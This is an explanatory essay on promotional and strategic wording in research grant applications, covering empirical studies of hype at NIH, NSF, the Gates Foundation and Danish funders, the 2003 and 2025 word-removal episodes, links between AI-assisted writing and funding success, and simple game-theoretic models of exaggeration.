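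By January 2025, nine months into the trial, 36 students had taken part. The promotional versions scored 0.067 points higher on a ten-point scale, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Millar and Budgell also found no significant effect on individual criteria, though the estimated effect on novelty was about half a point in favour of the promotional versions.

Some of the phrases added in the trial gave readers new information, such as that "an experienced radiologist" had conducted part of the study. This should have made an effect easier to find, because a reader might reasonably rate the researchers as more competent after learning it. The students apparently didn't, or the difference was too small to detect.

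However, these are interim results from a small sample, and the effect in the funding studies is also small. If a funder scored every proposal and funded the top 17.4%, promotional words could raise an average applicant's chance to 19.7% by increasing the score by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. A simple trial would need roughly 2,000 readers for each version to detect that reliably. Millar and Budgell need far fewer because they tested a much larger increase in promotional language, adding six phrases, which raises the share of promotional words in a 300-word abstract by at least two percentage points. But 36 students are probably too few to rule out a modest effect.

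Grant reviewers might also behave differently from the students. As experts who have read hundreds of proposals, they might be better at ignoring hype. But they also have to choose between proposals they like equally, which the students never did. The trial is therefore some evidence that promotional words don't easily sway readers, but not strong evidence about grants.

### Who uses more promotional language

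If promotional language helps, it helps some groups more than others, because they use more of it. In the Danish data, promotional words made up 1.2% of proposals from the youngest applicants and 0.8% from the oldest. The figure was 1.0% for men and 0.9% for women, although men and women in the youngest group used about the same amount. It was 1.1% for applicants who asked for the most money and 0.9% for those who asked for the least.

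Qiu and colleagues don't establish why younger scientists and people asking for large sums use more promotional language. Younger scientists may need bolder claims to make up for a shorter record, or they may have learned to write proposals when this style was already common. People asking for large sums have more to gain from impressing reviewers, but large projects are more likely to actually be "comprehensive" or "multidisciplinary", both of which are in the lexicon.

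The age gap in promotional language is a full standard deviation, so if the language causes the funding, it would raise the youngest applicants' chances by about two percentage points. The gap between men and women matters much less. Even if the odds ratio is causal, 0.1 points more promotional language would raise a 17.4% chance of funding to only 18.0%. Men in the Danish data were also no more likely to win than women with similar records and proposals (odds ratio 0.91, confidence interval 0.80 to 1.04).

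In an invited commentary on the study, the physicians Maya Iyer and Reshma Jagsi warn against simply telling women to promote themselves more. Quoted in Healio's *Women less likely to use promotional language in research grant applications* (2024), they cite research in which people see women who self-promote as less likeable and harder to work with. Senior women may have learned this from experience, which would fit the finding that the gap is absent among the youngest applicants. Iyer and Jagsi also want to know whether reviewers ask women more often than men to soften their language.

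If this objection is right, the same adjective could help one applicant and hurt another. The odds ratio of 1.47 is an average over everyone who applied, and women who currently write modestly might not see the same benefit if they used more promotional language. The objection is strongest when reviewers know who the applicant is, because hiding applicants' names removes much of the opportunity to penalize a woman for sounding boastful.

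### Broad and narrow words at the Gates Foundation

Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray used the Gates Foundation's internal data to study why women got lower scores even though the foundation hid applicants' names from reviewers. Women were 16% less likely than men to get a high score, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where Murray is a professor.

Kolev and colleagues traced the gap between men's and women's scores to word choice. Women tended to use narrow words, which are specific to a topic, and reviewers tended to give proposals with such words lower scores. To make up an example, "infection" would suit many health proposals, while "schistosome", a kind of parasitic worm, would suit only a few. The gap disappeared once the researchers controlled for measures of the wording in titles and descriptions.

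Replacing "schistosome" with "infection" makes the wording broader, but it removes information and adds no praise, so it is closer to tailoring than to hype. The study therefore can't confirm that promotional adjectives work. It does suggest that the way applicants present their work can matter even when reviewers don't know their names or reputations.

But perhaps applicants who used broad words also proposed projects with wider uses, and reviewers preferred those projects. If so, a woman studying one parasite couldn't raise her score just by using broader words.

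Kolev and colleagues found that the wording associated with higher scores did not predict more innovative results. This makes it less convincing that broad words marked out the better projects, because those projects should then have done better. Innovation is hard to measure, and a project can be worth funding without producing any, but the reviewers may well have been rewarding a writing style that revealed little about the research. In the Danish study, however, promotional proposals led to papers in more prominent journals. Both findings can be true because the two teams measured different kinds of wording and different outcomes.

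## How funding calls and reviewers change what applicants claim

Some of the hype in applications may start with the funder, since applicants can learn what it wants from its calls, criteria, staff and past awards.

### Promotional words in funding calls

After the first study of hype in NIH applications came out, some commentators asked whether NIH shared the blame. So Millar and colleagues searched for the same 139 adjectives in all 16,495 funding calls in NIH's archive from 1992 to 2020, and found all but one. The combined frequency of these adjectives rose by 41%, from 7,737 to 10,914 per million words.

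Much of this rise may not be hype. "Key" gained 1,003 uses per million words and "senior" gained 555, together about half of the net increase. NIH applicants must fill in a "Senior/Key Person Profile" form, so both words probably spread through standard instructions. Millar and colleagues acknowledge that "key", "successful" and "scalable" may not be hype in a funding call. The buzzwords stayed rare. "Transformative" did not appear in the 1992 calls and by 2020 had reached only 16 uses per million words, or about one use for every six calls of average length.

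Millar and colleagues also compared how often each word appeared in applications each year with the share of that year's calls that contained it. The correlation was stronger than 0.5 for 55 of the 138 words and above 0.9 for nine, including "transformative", "impactful" and "sustainable". They conclude that applicants may be using more hype partly in response to NIH's instructions.

This is weak evidence that the calls caused the hype. As with applications and papers, two series that both rise for decades will correlate even if neither affects the other, and longer calls alone could raise the share containing a word. Millar and colleagues also compared only values from the same year (a lag of zero). Scientists take months to write an application and NIH takes months to review it, so a word that applicants copied from a 2010 call should mostly turn up in grants from 2011 or later. From same-year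 values, we can't tell whether applicants copied NIH, NIH staff copied applicants, or both followed the same fashion.

The researchers also didn't link applications to the calls they answered, so nobody knows whether scientists who answered a call containing "transformative" used the word more than those who answered other calls. A more convincing study would compare applications that the same scientists wrote for both kinds of call.

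Some results don't fit the idea that applicants imitate funding calls. Three of the 55 strong correlations, for "major", "compelling" and "imperative", are negative. "Major" became rarer in applications while apparently becoming more common in the calls. The other 83 words showed no strong correlation, although nearly all the words in the lexicon became more common in applications.

### What NIH tells reviewers to look for

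Like the ERC's, NIH's review criteria invite promotional claims. Until January 2025, reviewers scored applications separately on five criteria, including significance and innovation. For innovation, they considered whether the applicant would challenge current thinking with novel concepts, methods or instruments.

Under the current framework, reviewers give significance and innovation a single score for the importance of the research. NIH also tells them that a project can be critically important without any novel concepts or methods. This should have made claiming novelty less rewarding relative to claiming importance. If the criteria drive the wording, "novel" should have become less common relative to words like "critical" in applications since the framework took effect. Nobody seems to have checked, and it would be hard to separate any such change from the effect of language models, which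 spread over the same period.

Some evidence suggests that criteria can change applicants' wording at NSF, which asks them to describe the "broader impacts" of their research. *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites two earlier studies for the claim that this requirement produced formulaic statements about participation.

NIH institutes now also announce priorities without writing new calls. They list topics of interest on a "Highlighted Topics" website, which the agency launched in 2025, according to NIH's *Accelerating Research, Cutting Red Tape*. A short list of topics gives applicants less wording to copy than a full call does, but it still gives them a reason to present an existing project as fitting one of them.

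### Applicants who admit to exaggerating

Interviews can sometimes show whether applicants believe what they write, but word counts can't. Research councils in Britain and Australia used to require applicants to predict how their work would benefit people outside academia. *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?* (Jenn Chubb and Richard Watermeyer, 2017) analyses what 50 academics in the two countries thought of these impact statements.

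*Impact sensationalism* (Chubb and Watermeyer, 2016) reports that many academics described embellishing or inventing benefits. "If I want to do basic science I have to tell you lies," said one British professor. Another, asked about such a claim, replied: "Would I believe it? No, would it help me get the money – yes." The requirement to state practical benefits troubled academics in theoretical fields most, presumably because they had the fewest to offer.

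British applicants who saw no route to impact could say so in the impact section of the form and explain why. The councils also said repeatedly that they judged applications primarily on the excellence of the research. But applicants couldn't be sure that reviewers would follow this policy. Some interviewees said that impact did not decide their own assessments of grants, while others said it did. An applicant who doesn't know which kind of reviewer to expect may find it safer to claim an impact, because the claim will please one kind and the other will probably ignore it.

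Aidan Byrne, a former head of the Australian Research Council, disputed that invention was widespread. He said that a small number of proposals went too far but most were accurate, and that expert reviewers are good at judging what is plausible.

Even if reviewers are as sharp as Byrne thinks, applicants may have reason to exaggerate. Suppose most applicants claim twice the benefit they expect, and reviewers respond by halving every claim, a correction called reviewer discounting. Applicants who doubled their claims then get roughly the right amount of credit, while an honest applicant gets credit for only half the benefit they expect. This would explain why several interviewees described embellishment as a matter of survival.

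Chubb and Watermeyer don't report how many of their 50 interviewees admitted to exaggerating, and the interviewees may not be typical. One Australian professor claimed that any academic who had never bluffed or lied for a grant would be in trouble with their head of department, but this is a guess about other people. Other interviewees denied being dishonest. A lecturer described impact statements as "maybe being imaginative" about how the research might fit into a bigger picture. Chubb and Watermeyer note that there is little evidence on whether impact statements affect funding decisions, and that the press sensationalised their findings.

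The interviewees described overstating the benefits of their research. None of those quoted described making a problem sound worse than it was, but that may only be because the councils asked about benefits. If a funder asked how serious the problem was, applicants might exaggerate that too.

### Changing the words or changing the research

Some scientists choose a different project to suit the funder, which takes much more work than rewriting an impact statement. For *The art of getting funded*, Laudel (2006) interviewed experimental physicists at Australian and German universities, who depended increasingly on outside money as university budgets shrank. Their strategies for choosing funders and adapting their research to them differed between the two countries and between top scientists and the rest. Laudel found that adapting affected the content and quality of the research.

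Tailoring is only one option for scientists when money is short. Laudel (2023), in *Researchers' responses to their funding situation*, notes that they can also try to change the funding environment, find money in other ways or use it differently. Still, Serrano Velarde (2018), in *The Way We Ask for Money*, reads earlier evidence as suggesting that competition for grants leads researchers to fit their agendas to funding programmes and avoid risky projects.

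In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the Harvard Business School economist Kyle Myers estimated how much extra money it takes to get scientists to move further from their previous work. He based this on who applied to targeted NIH calls, each of which sets aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow subject such as paediatric brain tumours. A scientist who already studies these tumours might apply for a small sum, while one who studies tumours in adults might need a larger sum to switch. His model also accounts for how many competitors scientists expect.

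He measured how similar a scientist's earlier publications were to a call by comparing the terms in each, giving more weight to rare terms that both contained. Similarity mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the effect of similarity on whether a scientist applied was about 100 times as large in the top percentile as at the 80th.

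In the working paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimated that shifting a scientist's research direction by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. This is not a big shift. In an online appendix, Myers considers scientists who have just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be a close next project, and testing a vaccine against the monkey equivalent of HIV, also in rhesus monkeys, would be one standard deviation further away. In a later blog post, *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) put the cost of a 30% change of direction at about $4 million, more than NIH awards under any of its common types of grant.

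These figures may be too high for an ordinary change of topic. NIH staff told Myers that they often use targeted calls to fill gaps in what the agency funds, so scientists may already dislike those topics. The estimates also come from laboratory medicine, where a single piece of equipment routinely costs over $100,000. Researchers who need little more than a computer might switch for much less. Myers also writes that changes of around 30% are common in his data, so some scientists evidently make them for the money offered, probably those who find the new topic unusually attractive or easy.

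The money did affect the winners' research. Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years, which suggests that many scientists return to their old interests when the grant runs out. Myers measured the shift in subject by comparing texts, so part of it could be a change in how winners described their work.

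Adding promotional adjectives to an application takes very little effort compared with changing the research. So if a funder's preferences suddenly change, we expect the wording of applications to change quickly and the research to change less.

### What scientists did when Congress objected in 2003

In July 2003, Congressman Patrick Toomey proposed cancelling five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. The House rejected his amendment by two votes. A few months later, a congressional aide mistakenly sent NIH a list of more than 250 other grants, most also concerning sex or drug use. NIH reviewed and defended them all, and nobody lost funding.

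Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, examined whether the affair had changed what these scientists did anyway. She interviewed 30 of them in 2005 and 2006, then surveyed all 162 and received 82 replies. Of those who replied, 51% said they now removed "red flag" words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of their applications. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'."

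Fewer of them changed their research. Seven percent reframed studies to make them less sensitive, for example by studying sexual health in married heterosexual couples instead of single people from sexual minorities, and 17% dropped studies or chose not to renew them. Kempner writes in the abstract that a quarter eliminated entire topics, but that figure seems to include those who only reframed their studies. We would expect this pattern if applicants find it easier to change their wording than their topics.

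More than half of the respondents thought NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour, but only a third thought their own chances had fallen. Kempner attributes the difference to their belief that self-censorship would protect them. The scientists said NIH project officers, the staff who advise applicants, often recommended removing the words. Some of this advice went beyond wording, and one scientist said that following it honestly would have meant doing a different project.

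The survey covered only people whom politicians had publicly singled out, and half of them didn't answer. Those most affected by the controversy may have been more likely to respond, so the percentages could be too high even for this group. They would almost certainly be lower among other NIH applicants.

### The removal of diversity language in 2025

The change in 2025 was much larger because the funder demanded different words. NIH guidance of 4 March 2025, quoted by Xie and colleagues, covered grants that did not support diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) activities but contained language related to them. Staff had to request an updated application or progress report with "the DEI language removed" before releasing the next year's money. A federal court struck down the directives in June 2025.

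Xie and colleagues compared the public summaries of continuing grants in 2024 and 2025, looking for 235 terms that NIH later reportedly used to screen applications. Of 5,461 grants whose summaries had contained at least one of these terms, 2,169 (40%) had summaries with none within a year. In the previous year, the same happened to 4 of 5,242. Harmless uses such as "a minority of cells" mostly survived, so whoever edited the summaries paid attention to meaning.

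These edits were a condition for continuing a grant the scientist had already won, unlike the changes an applicant makes in the hope of impressing reviewers. Xie and colleagues couldn't observe who made the edits, but both scientists and officials probably played a part. Medthority (2025) reported that some medical researchers told Reuters they had censored their own diversity language to improve their odds of getting grants, while others said NIH officials had told them to remove it.

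The timing also makes it harder to attribute the drop in diversity language to the new administration. A BMJ study of 17,701 new NIH awards found that diversity words became 25% less frequent between January 2024 and June 2025. But the steepest fall, from 11.11 to 5.42 per 1,000 words, came between October and November 2024, according to BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024*. That was two months before the administration took office, and the scientists would have written those applications long before the election.

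Part of the explanation may be that people edited the records after NIH issued the grants. Among continuing grants issued before 20 January 2025, Xie and colleagues found changes in 23% of the summaries with flagged terms and in under 1% of the others. October may also have been an unusually high month, since the fall over the whole period was only half the fall in that single month. The BMJ study's comparison of the same grants over time is more convincing. In 1,967 pairs of abstracts, diversity words disappeared at ten times the rate of other words.

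It is harder to tell whether the research changed too. Xie and colleagues had reviewers compare the old and new summaries of 70 projects that had stopped naming a racial or ethnic population. The reviewers disagreed fairly often at first, but eventually judged that the edit had changed a stated aim, exposure, outcome or intervention in 49 projects and only the wording in 20.

Clinical trial records give some idea of what the scientists were actually doing. The table compares projects that stopped naming a population with projects whose summaries stayed the same. The first row covers the category NIH uses to count spending on minority health. Software assigns this category based on the text of each grant.

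| Outcome | Summary unchanged | Summary no longer named the population |
|---|---|---|
| Project stayed in NIH's minority health category | 99.4% | 15.7% |
| Linked trial stopped or was on hold | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Trial's eligibility criteria no longer named the population | 4.8% | 15.6% |
| New trial naming the population | 6.2% | 6.4% |

NIH's count changed far more than the trials did. The projects that dropped the name had only 8 stopped trials and 7 changed sets of criteria, so the differences in the second and third rows could be due to chance. But the samples are also too small to rule out a substantial effect, and many projects have no trial to check. This is consistent with wording changing more readily than research, but it doesn't show that the research stayed the same.

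The edits could easily mislead someone who used NIH's categories to see what it funds. NIH's published spending on minority health fell from $2.6 billion in 2024 to $1.9 billion in 2025. Among the grants that Xie and colleagues analysed, about a fifth of the net fall came from still-funded projects that no longer named the population.

Rewording did not protect everyone. NIH at some point terminated 47% of the grants that named sexual and gender minorities, compared with 5% of all grants, although it may since have reinstated most of them. After adjusting for the number of flagged terms, the NIH institute and the type of grant, Xie and colleagues found that grants naming these minorities were still 38 percentage points more likely to be terminated. For Black and Hispanic populations, the adjusted differences were at most about three points. Xie and colleagues infer that the objection was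 to the population itself rather than to the wording.

The share of new NIH grants containing a flagged term had also risen before 2025, from 6.4% in 2015 to 15.8% in 2024. Xie and colleagues found a similar rise when they followed the same investigators over time, so the growth didn't come mainly from new people entering the system. Some scientists may have adopted the terms because funders then seemed to like them. Others may have become more interested in inequality, or picked up the language from colleagues.

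### Economists changed topics too

Researchers may also react when their own grant isn't at stake. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, compared economics working papers from American universities that rely heavily on federal research money with those from universities that rely on it less. The papers, which economists post before journals review them, date from January 2020 to June 2026. After news of the flagged words broke in early 2025, the share of papers using them in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points more at the more dependent universities.

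About half of this decline came from papers whose main research question concerned one of these subjects, so the economists had partly moved to other topics, or at least posted fewer papers on these. This seems at odds with Myers's finding that scientists change topic only for large sums. But switching may be much easier for economists than for virologists, because economists can often start a new project without buying equipment, and many have several unfinished papers to choose from.

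The decline also appeared in papers that didn't acknowledge federal funding, which Rohner and colleagues interpret as a sign of self-censorship. Their result depends somewhat on how they classify economists. When they used only each economist's own university and ignored co-authors' universities, the estimated decline was 1.2 points and could have been due to chance. The study covers working papers, so it doesn't show how the same economists write grant applications.

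### Writing for software and for reviewers

The screening was still going on in May 2026, when an NIH program director told Government Executive (2026) that the agency was flagging terms in the name of its priorities, but that the terms really identified groups of people and topics not to study. Applicants now have to satisfy both the screen and the scientists who review the application, and wording that satisfies one may not satisfy the other.

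Prairie View A&M University, in Texas, gives its researchers a list of reportedly flagged terms, but warns that replacements that obscure the science or the population can cause problems with reviewers. Replacing "sex workers" with "women at risk" may get an application past a keyword search, but a reviewer needs to know who the study is about to judge whether the sampling plan makes sense. Deleting a promotional word such as "groundbreaking" doesn't remove information that reviewers need.

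### Proposals that resemble last year's winners

Funders also influence applicants through the projects they fund. Anyone can read the abstracts of recent NIH and NSF grants, and language models have probably learned from many of them. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that proposals with more signs of AI writing were more similar to what the same agency had funded the year before.

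Researchers obtained about 4,100 NIH proposals and 1,600 NSF proposals, including rejected ones, from two large American research universities. To estimate what share of the sentences in an abstract a language model had altered, they had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021, before such tools were common, and compared its word choices with those in the originals. For most later abstracts, the estimated share was either close to zero or around 10–15%.

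To measure how distinctive each proposal was, they used software that represents abstracts as points in space, with similar abstracts close together. They ranked proposals by their average distance from everything the agency had funded in the previous year, and did the same for the public abstracts of funded grants. Among these public abstracts, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI use was associated with a drop of about five percentile points in the distinctiveness ranking at NSF and four at NIH.

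At NIH, the same difference in AI use was associated with a success rate about four percentage points higher. Qian and colleagues detected no link at NSF, but they had fewer than half as many proposals there, so they could more easily have missed one.

Qian and colleagues compared each investigator's proposals with others by the same person, so the results can't simply reflect better scientists using AI more. But these are still correlations, and they don't claim that AI use causes success. A scientist might use AI for a safe, conventional project and write a riskier one by hand, and the first could win funding because it is safer. Hype could also explain part of the difference at NIH, since language models seem prone to promotional words.

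The study also does not show that NIH reviewers reward proposals for resembling earlier winners. AI use was associated with greater resemblance at both NIH and NSF, but with more success only at NIH. If resemblance itself helped proposals win grants, we might expect AI use to be associated with some increase in success at NSF too. Qian and colleagues suggest that NIH may favour incremental, feasible projects more than NSF does, but call this speculative.

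The resemblance probably comes from the later proposals' content rather than their style. When the team had a language model rewrite the 2021 abstracts, their average distance from funded work barely changed. Yet proposals with more AI use were no further from the investigator's own previous proposals. These scientists may be making their proposals more like funded work without leaving their field, for example by submitting the most conventional of their existing ideas or stressing the parts that fit recent grants. That would take far less effort than the changes of topic that Myers studied.

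## What the wording of applications can reveal about a funder

What applicants write depends on the drawbacks to them of making a claim and on how much the funder would reward it. We can use a small model of this trade-off to work out how much the applications alone reveal about the funder. The model is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has fitted it to real applications.

### A reward for alarm

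Suppose every applicant has to state how likely some catastrophe is. An applicant believes the probability is r percent and writes s percent. The funder gives more money for work on larger risks, so each percentage point the applicant states is worth b, for a total of b·s.

An applicant who misstates the risk faces a penalty of (k/2)(s − r)², where k measures how much the applicant minds. The penalty could be a bad conscience or the danger that an expert reviewer will notice. Because the gap between s and r is squared, overstating the risk by ten points carries four times the penalty of overstating it by five.

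The applicant picks the s that makes b·s − (k/2)(s − r)² as large as possible. One more point always brings in b, while its cost, k(s − r), grows as the exaggeration grows. The applicant stops where the two are equal:

s = r + b/k

The exaggeration is therefore b/k, whatever the applicant believes. If b is 1 and k is 0.2, it is five percentage points. An applicant who believes the figure is 10% writes 15%, and one who believes it is 30% writes 35%.

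A reviewer who knows b and k can subtract five points from every figure to recover what each applicant believes. The exaggeration then misleads nobody, but applicants still have a reason to exaggerate, because an extra point in the application raises the reviewer's corrected figure by a point and so is still worth b. If an applicant believes 10% and writes 10%, the reviewer concludes that they believe only 5%.

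With these numbers, each applicant loses 2.5 units by exaggerating but would lose 5 units of credit by being honest. So they all exaggerate, and each gets the same credit as if everyone had been honest and reviewers had believed them. They would be better off if everyone obeyed a rule against exaggeration, but each could then gain by breaking it.

Someone who studies the applications sees only s. If the average figure rises from 15% to 20%, the funder may have doubled its reward for alarm, applicants may have become five percentage points more worried, or k may have halved because applicants no longer feel bad about doing what their colleagues do.

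### A reward for moderation

A funder might instead dislike extreme figures in either direction. Suppose it prefers a moderate figure m and penalises applicants by (a/2)(s − m)², where a measures how strongly it objects. Without any reward for alarm, the applicant now balances the discomfort of misstating the risk against the penalty for straying from m. The best choice is a weighted average of the two figures:

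s = (k·r + a·m)/(k + a)

If a = k, the applicant writes the number halfway between what they believe and m. If m is 10%, someone who believes 50% writes 30%, and someone who believes 2% writes 6%.

| What the applicant believes | Figure with no incentive | Figure with a reward for alarm (b/k = 5 points) | Figure with a reward for moderation (a = k, m = 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 7% | 6% |
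| 10% | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| 30% | 30% | 35% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 30% |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 48 points | 48 points | 24 points |

When a funder rewards alarm, all applicants raise their risk estimates by the same amount, so the gap between the most and least worried stays the same. When a funder rewards moderation, the gap narrows because the least worried applicants overstate the risk and the most worried understate it.

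In practice it would be hard to infer a funder's preference from the gap, because applicants might dislike standing out from their colleagues. If m is the figure that colleagues usually give, the same formula describes applicants' behavior without involving the funder.

A funder could also reward both alarm and moderation. The applicant then writes (k·r + a·m + b)/(k + a). They would write the same figure for a funder that rewarded only moderation but preferred the higher figure m + b/a. With a = k and b/k at five points, m + b/a is 15%. So the applications can't show whether a funder rewards alarm or just considers 15% moderate.

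The gap also depends on how people exaggerate. If applicants double their figures instead of adding five points, 2% becomes 4% and 30% becomes 60%, so the gap widens from 28 to 56 points, although the higher figure is still 15 times the lower one. A researcher would have to know whether applicants add or multiply before interpreting the gap.

The moderation formula also assumes that the funder reacts to the number on the page, perhaps because a cautious board will see it. A reviewer who knew the formula could infer from a stated 30% that the applicant believed 50%. If the funder objected to the belief itself, writing 30% would then not protect the applicant, and the formula would no longer hold.

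### Cheap talk

The penalty for misstating the risk, k, is essential to the model. If k were zero, every applicant would write the highest figure available, and reviewers would learn nothing from it.

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that take no money or effort to make and that the listener can't verify. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that such statements can still be informative if the two sides want similar enough things. The better-informed side reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and communication can improve as the two sides' interests converge. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in part of the proof, but the theorem stands.

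For example, suppose a risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The reviewer wants to spend an amount that fits the risk, and the applicant wants an amount that would fit a risk ten percentage points higher. The applicant can describe the risk as either "serious" or "grave".

In the informative equilibrium, applicants write "serious" if they believe the risk is below 30% and "grave" if they believe it is above. The reviewer therefore estimates the risk at 15% on reading "serious" and 65% on reading "grave". An applicant who believes the risk is exactly 30% wants the reviewer to act on 40%, which is 25 points from either estimate, so they are indifferent between the two words. More worried applicants prefer "grave" and less worried ones prefer "serious", so nobody gains by switching words.

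A third word wouldn't make communication more precise in this example, because too many applicants would choose the strongest one. If the applicant wanted the reviewer to act on a figure 25 or more points too high, even two words would be useless. Game theorists call this babbling. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, it also happens when one side's gain is always the other's loss.

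Promotional adjectives are close to cheap talk, since anyone can type "groundbreaking". They could still give reviewers a rough idea of which projects an applicant is most excited about. But cheap talk alone doesn't explain why applications have become more promotional. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) points out that the messages in a cheap-talk model are interchangeable. If everyone swapped the meanings of "serious" and "grave", reviewers would learn just as much as before.

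### What happens when lying has a cost

Inflated language does arise in models that penalize lying. One example in Kartik and colleagues is close to the reward for alarm described above, except that their b is the difference between what the sender and the receiver want, such as the ten points in the cheap-talk example. The sender's exaggeration again approaches b/k, but is smaller near zero.

This makes sense, because reviewers can't credit anyone with a belief below 0%. An applicant who sees no risk therefore loses nothing by saying so, and slightly more worried applicants need to exaggerate only a little to set themselves apart. If b/k is five points, their formula implies that someone who puts the risk at 1% adds about 2.5 points, someone at 4% adds about 4, and someone at 18% adds nearly the full 5. The simple model thus overstates how much people exaggerate if they consider a catastrophe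 very unlikely.

Applicants also can't exaggerate beyond a maximum, a limit that Kartik (2009) studies in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. An applicant who believes 97% can't write 102%, so the most worried applicants all make the strongest possible claim and reviewers can't tell them apart. Some who could have given a lower, more revealing figure make the same claim, because reviewers then assume they hold the average belief of that group. The weaker the deterrents to lying, the more applicants make the strongest claim.

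Applicants run out of stronger adjectives much sooner than they run out of higher percentages. Few people believe in a 97% chance of anything terrible, but once everyone with a good project calls it "groundbreaking", an applicant with an exceptional one has no stronger word left.

Kartik also considers people who can give a vague answer or none at all. If applicants can't lie and all want to look as worried as possible, silence doesn't help them. The most worried applicants state their risk estimates, then the next most worried do, and reviewers conclude that anyone who stays silent is hiding a low estimate. If lying has no consequences, the estimates are uninformative and applicants lose nothing by leaving them out. Real risk estimates fall between these two cases, since reviewers can't verify what an applicant believes but may find the estimate implausible.

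### Reviewers who take claims literally

The discussion so far has assumed that reviewers know how much to discount for exaggeration. Kartik and colleagues also consider an audience in which some people believe whatever they read, and the speaker cares about the average response. This resembles a grant panel that averages its members' scores.

Suppose an applicant wants the panel's average estimate to be three points too high. A third of the reviewers take figures literally, and the others correctly work out what the applicant believes. The applicant therefore adds nine points to the figure, so the literal readers' estimates are nine points too high and the panel's average is three points too high.

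If only a tenth of the reviewers were credulous, the applicant would have to add thirty points to get the same result. In this version of the model, making more reviewers sceptical therefore leads to more exaggeration, unless none of them are credulous. Real applicants would probably exaggerate much less, because the example leaves out other reasons not to lie.

Applicants may exaggerate even if no reviewer is credulous. Kartik and colleagues note that when there is a single reader, the sender only has to believe, perhaps wrongly, that the reader could be naive. This is a serious problem for inferring a funder's incentives from applications, because applicants respond to what they think reviewers reward, and they may be wrong, particularly if they rarely get useful feedback. Some of the British and Australian academics who exaggerated the benefits of their work didn't know whether reviewers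 cared.

### When some applicants exaggerate more than others

Reviewers can discount claims well only if applicants all exaggerate to about the same degree. Suppose two applicants both write 20%, but the more scrupulous one believes 15% and the other believes 5%. A reviewer who subtracts the average exaggeration of ten points credits both with 10%, which is too low for the first and too high for the second.

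*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses situations like this, in which people differ both in what they would do without an audience and in how easily they can game the system. As the stakes rise, their actions reveal more about their ability to game the system and less about what they would do without an audience.

Suppose applicants' beliefs have a standard deviation of ten points, and their exaggeration, which is unrelated to their beliefs, has a standard deviation of five. Beliefs then account for 80% of the variance in the figures they write. If the funder doubles its reward for alarming claims, everyone exaggerates twice as much and the share falls to 50%. A funder that rewards alarming claims more could therefore learn less from them.

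Frankel and Kartik also find that people's actions can become less informative to the original observers when additional observers can see those actions too. For example, reviewers might learn less from an abstract if the scientist who wrote it knows that journalists and other funders will also read it.

However, higher stakes don't always make information worse. *Stakes and Signals*, a working paper, compares Brazilian students' scores on the same standardised test when it was a low-stakes school assessment and when it decided admission to the country's top universities. The gap between rich and poor students was wider when the stakes were high, probably because wealthy students prepared for the exam. Yet the high-stakes scores predicted students' performance at university better.

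Something similar could happen with grants if scientists who present their ideas persuasively are also better at planning research. But the comparison is limited because an applicant can simply write down a higher number, while a student has to answer the questions correctly to get a higher score.

### Selection without misreporting

Applications can also look exaggerated even when every applicant is honest. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 900 believe the risk is 2% and 100 believe it is 30%. If 1% of the first group and 40% of the second apply for a grant, nine applicants will believe the risk is 2% and forty will believe it is 30%.

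The average figure in these 49 applications is about 25%, while the average belief in the whole field is 4.8%. Nobody has misreported anything, but someone who assumed that applicants thought like everyone else in the field would conclude that they had exaggerated by twenty points.

Selection can also produce a trend. If 5% of the less worried researchers had applied the year before, that year's average would have been about 15%. The rise to 25% could make it look as if the funder was rewarding alarm more, even though no researcher's beliefs or honesty had changed.

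The funder may still be partly responsible for the high average. In *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation*, Adda and Ottaviani model a process in which applying takes effort, so those with a better chance of winning are more likely to apply. If researchers who put the risk at 2% expect the funder to turn them down, they will likewise stay away. The average would then reflect what researchers think the funder wants, but it wouldn't show that any applicants overstate the risk.

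A funder can also change a field through the people it chooses. *Experimentation by industrial selection* (2017) argues that industry money can bias a scientific community without corrupting any individual scientist. This requires that scientists use different methods and that the system reward merit. If a company funds scientists whose methods tend to favour its product, those scientists can do more research and become more prominent.

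The same article warns that independent funding can make this bias worse unless it comes with additional restrictions. This is presumably because an independent funder who looks for strong track records will find them among the scientists industry has already supported.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

Researchers need more than the text of successful applications to tell these explanations apart. Four kinds of evidence would help, and the grant studies include two of them.

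| Evidence | What it can help show | Do grant studies have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected applications | Whether applicants who make stronger claims win more often | Yes: Peng and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues, and Qian and colleagues |
| An abrupt change in what a funder accepts | Whether applicants change their wording in response | Yes, but mainly for words to avoid: Kempner, and Xie and colleagues |
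| The same applicant writing to two funders | How the funders' incentives differ | No |
| Private estimates alongside stated ones | How much applicants exaggerate | No, though some academics admitted to exaggerating in interviews |

Rejected applications are less conclusive evidence about a funder than they seem. In the model with a reward for alarm, reviewers correct perfectly for exaggeration, yet applicants who write higher figures still get more money because they actually believe the risk is larger. Promotional proposals could likewise get more money if the applicants who write them have better ideas.

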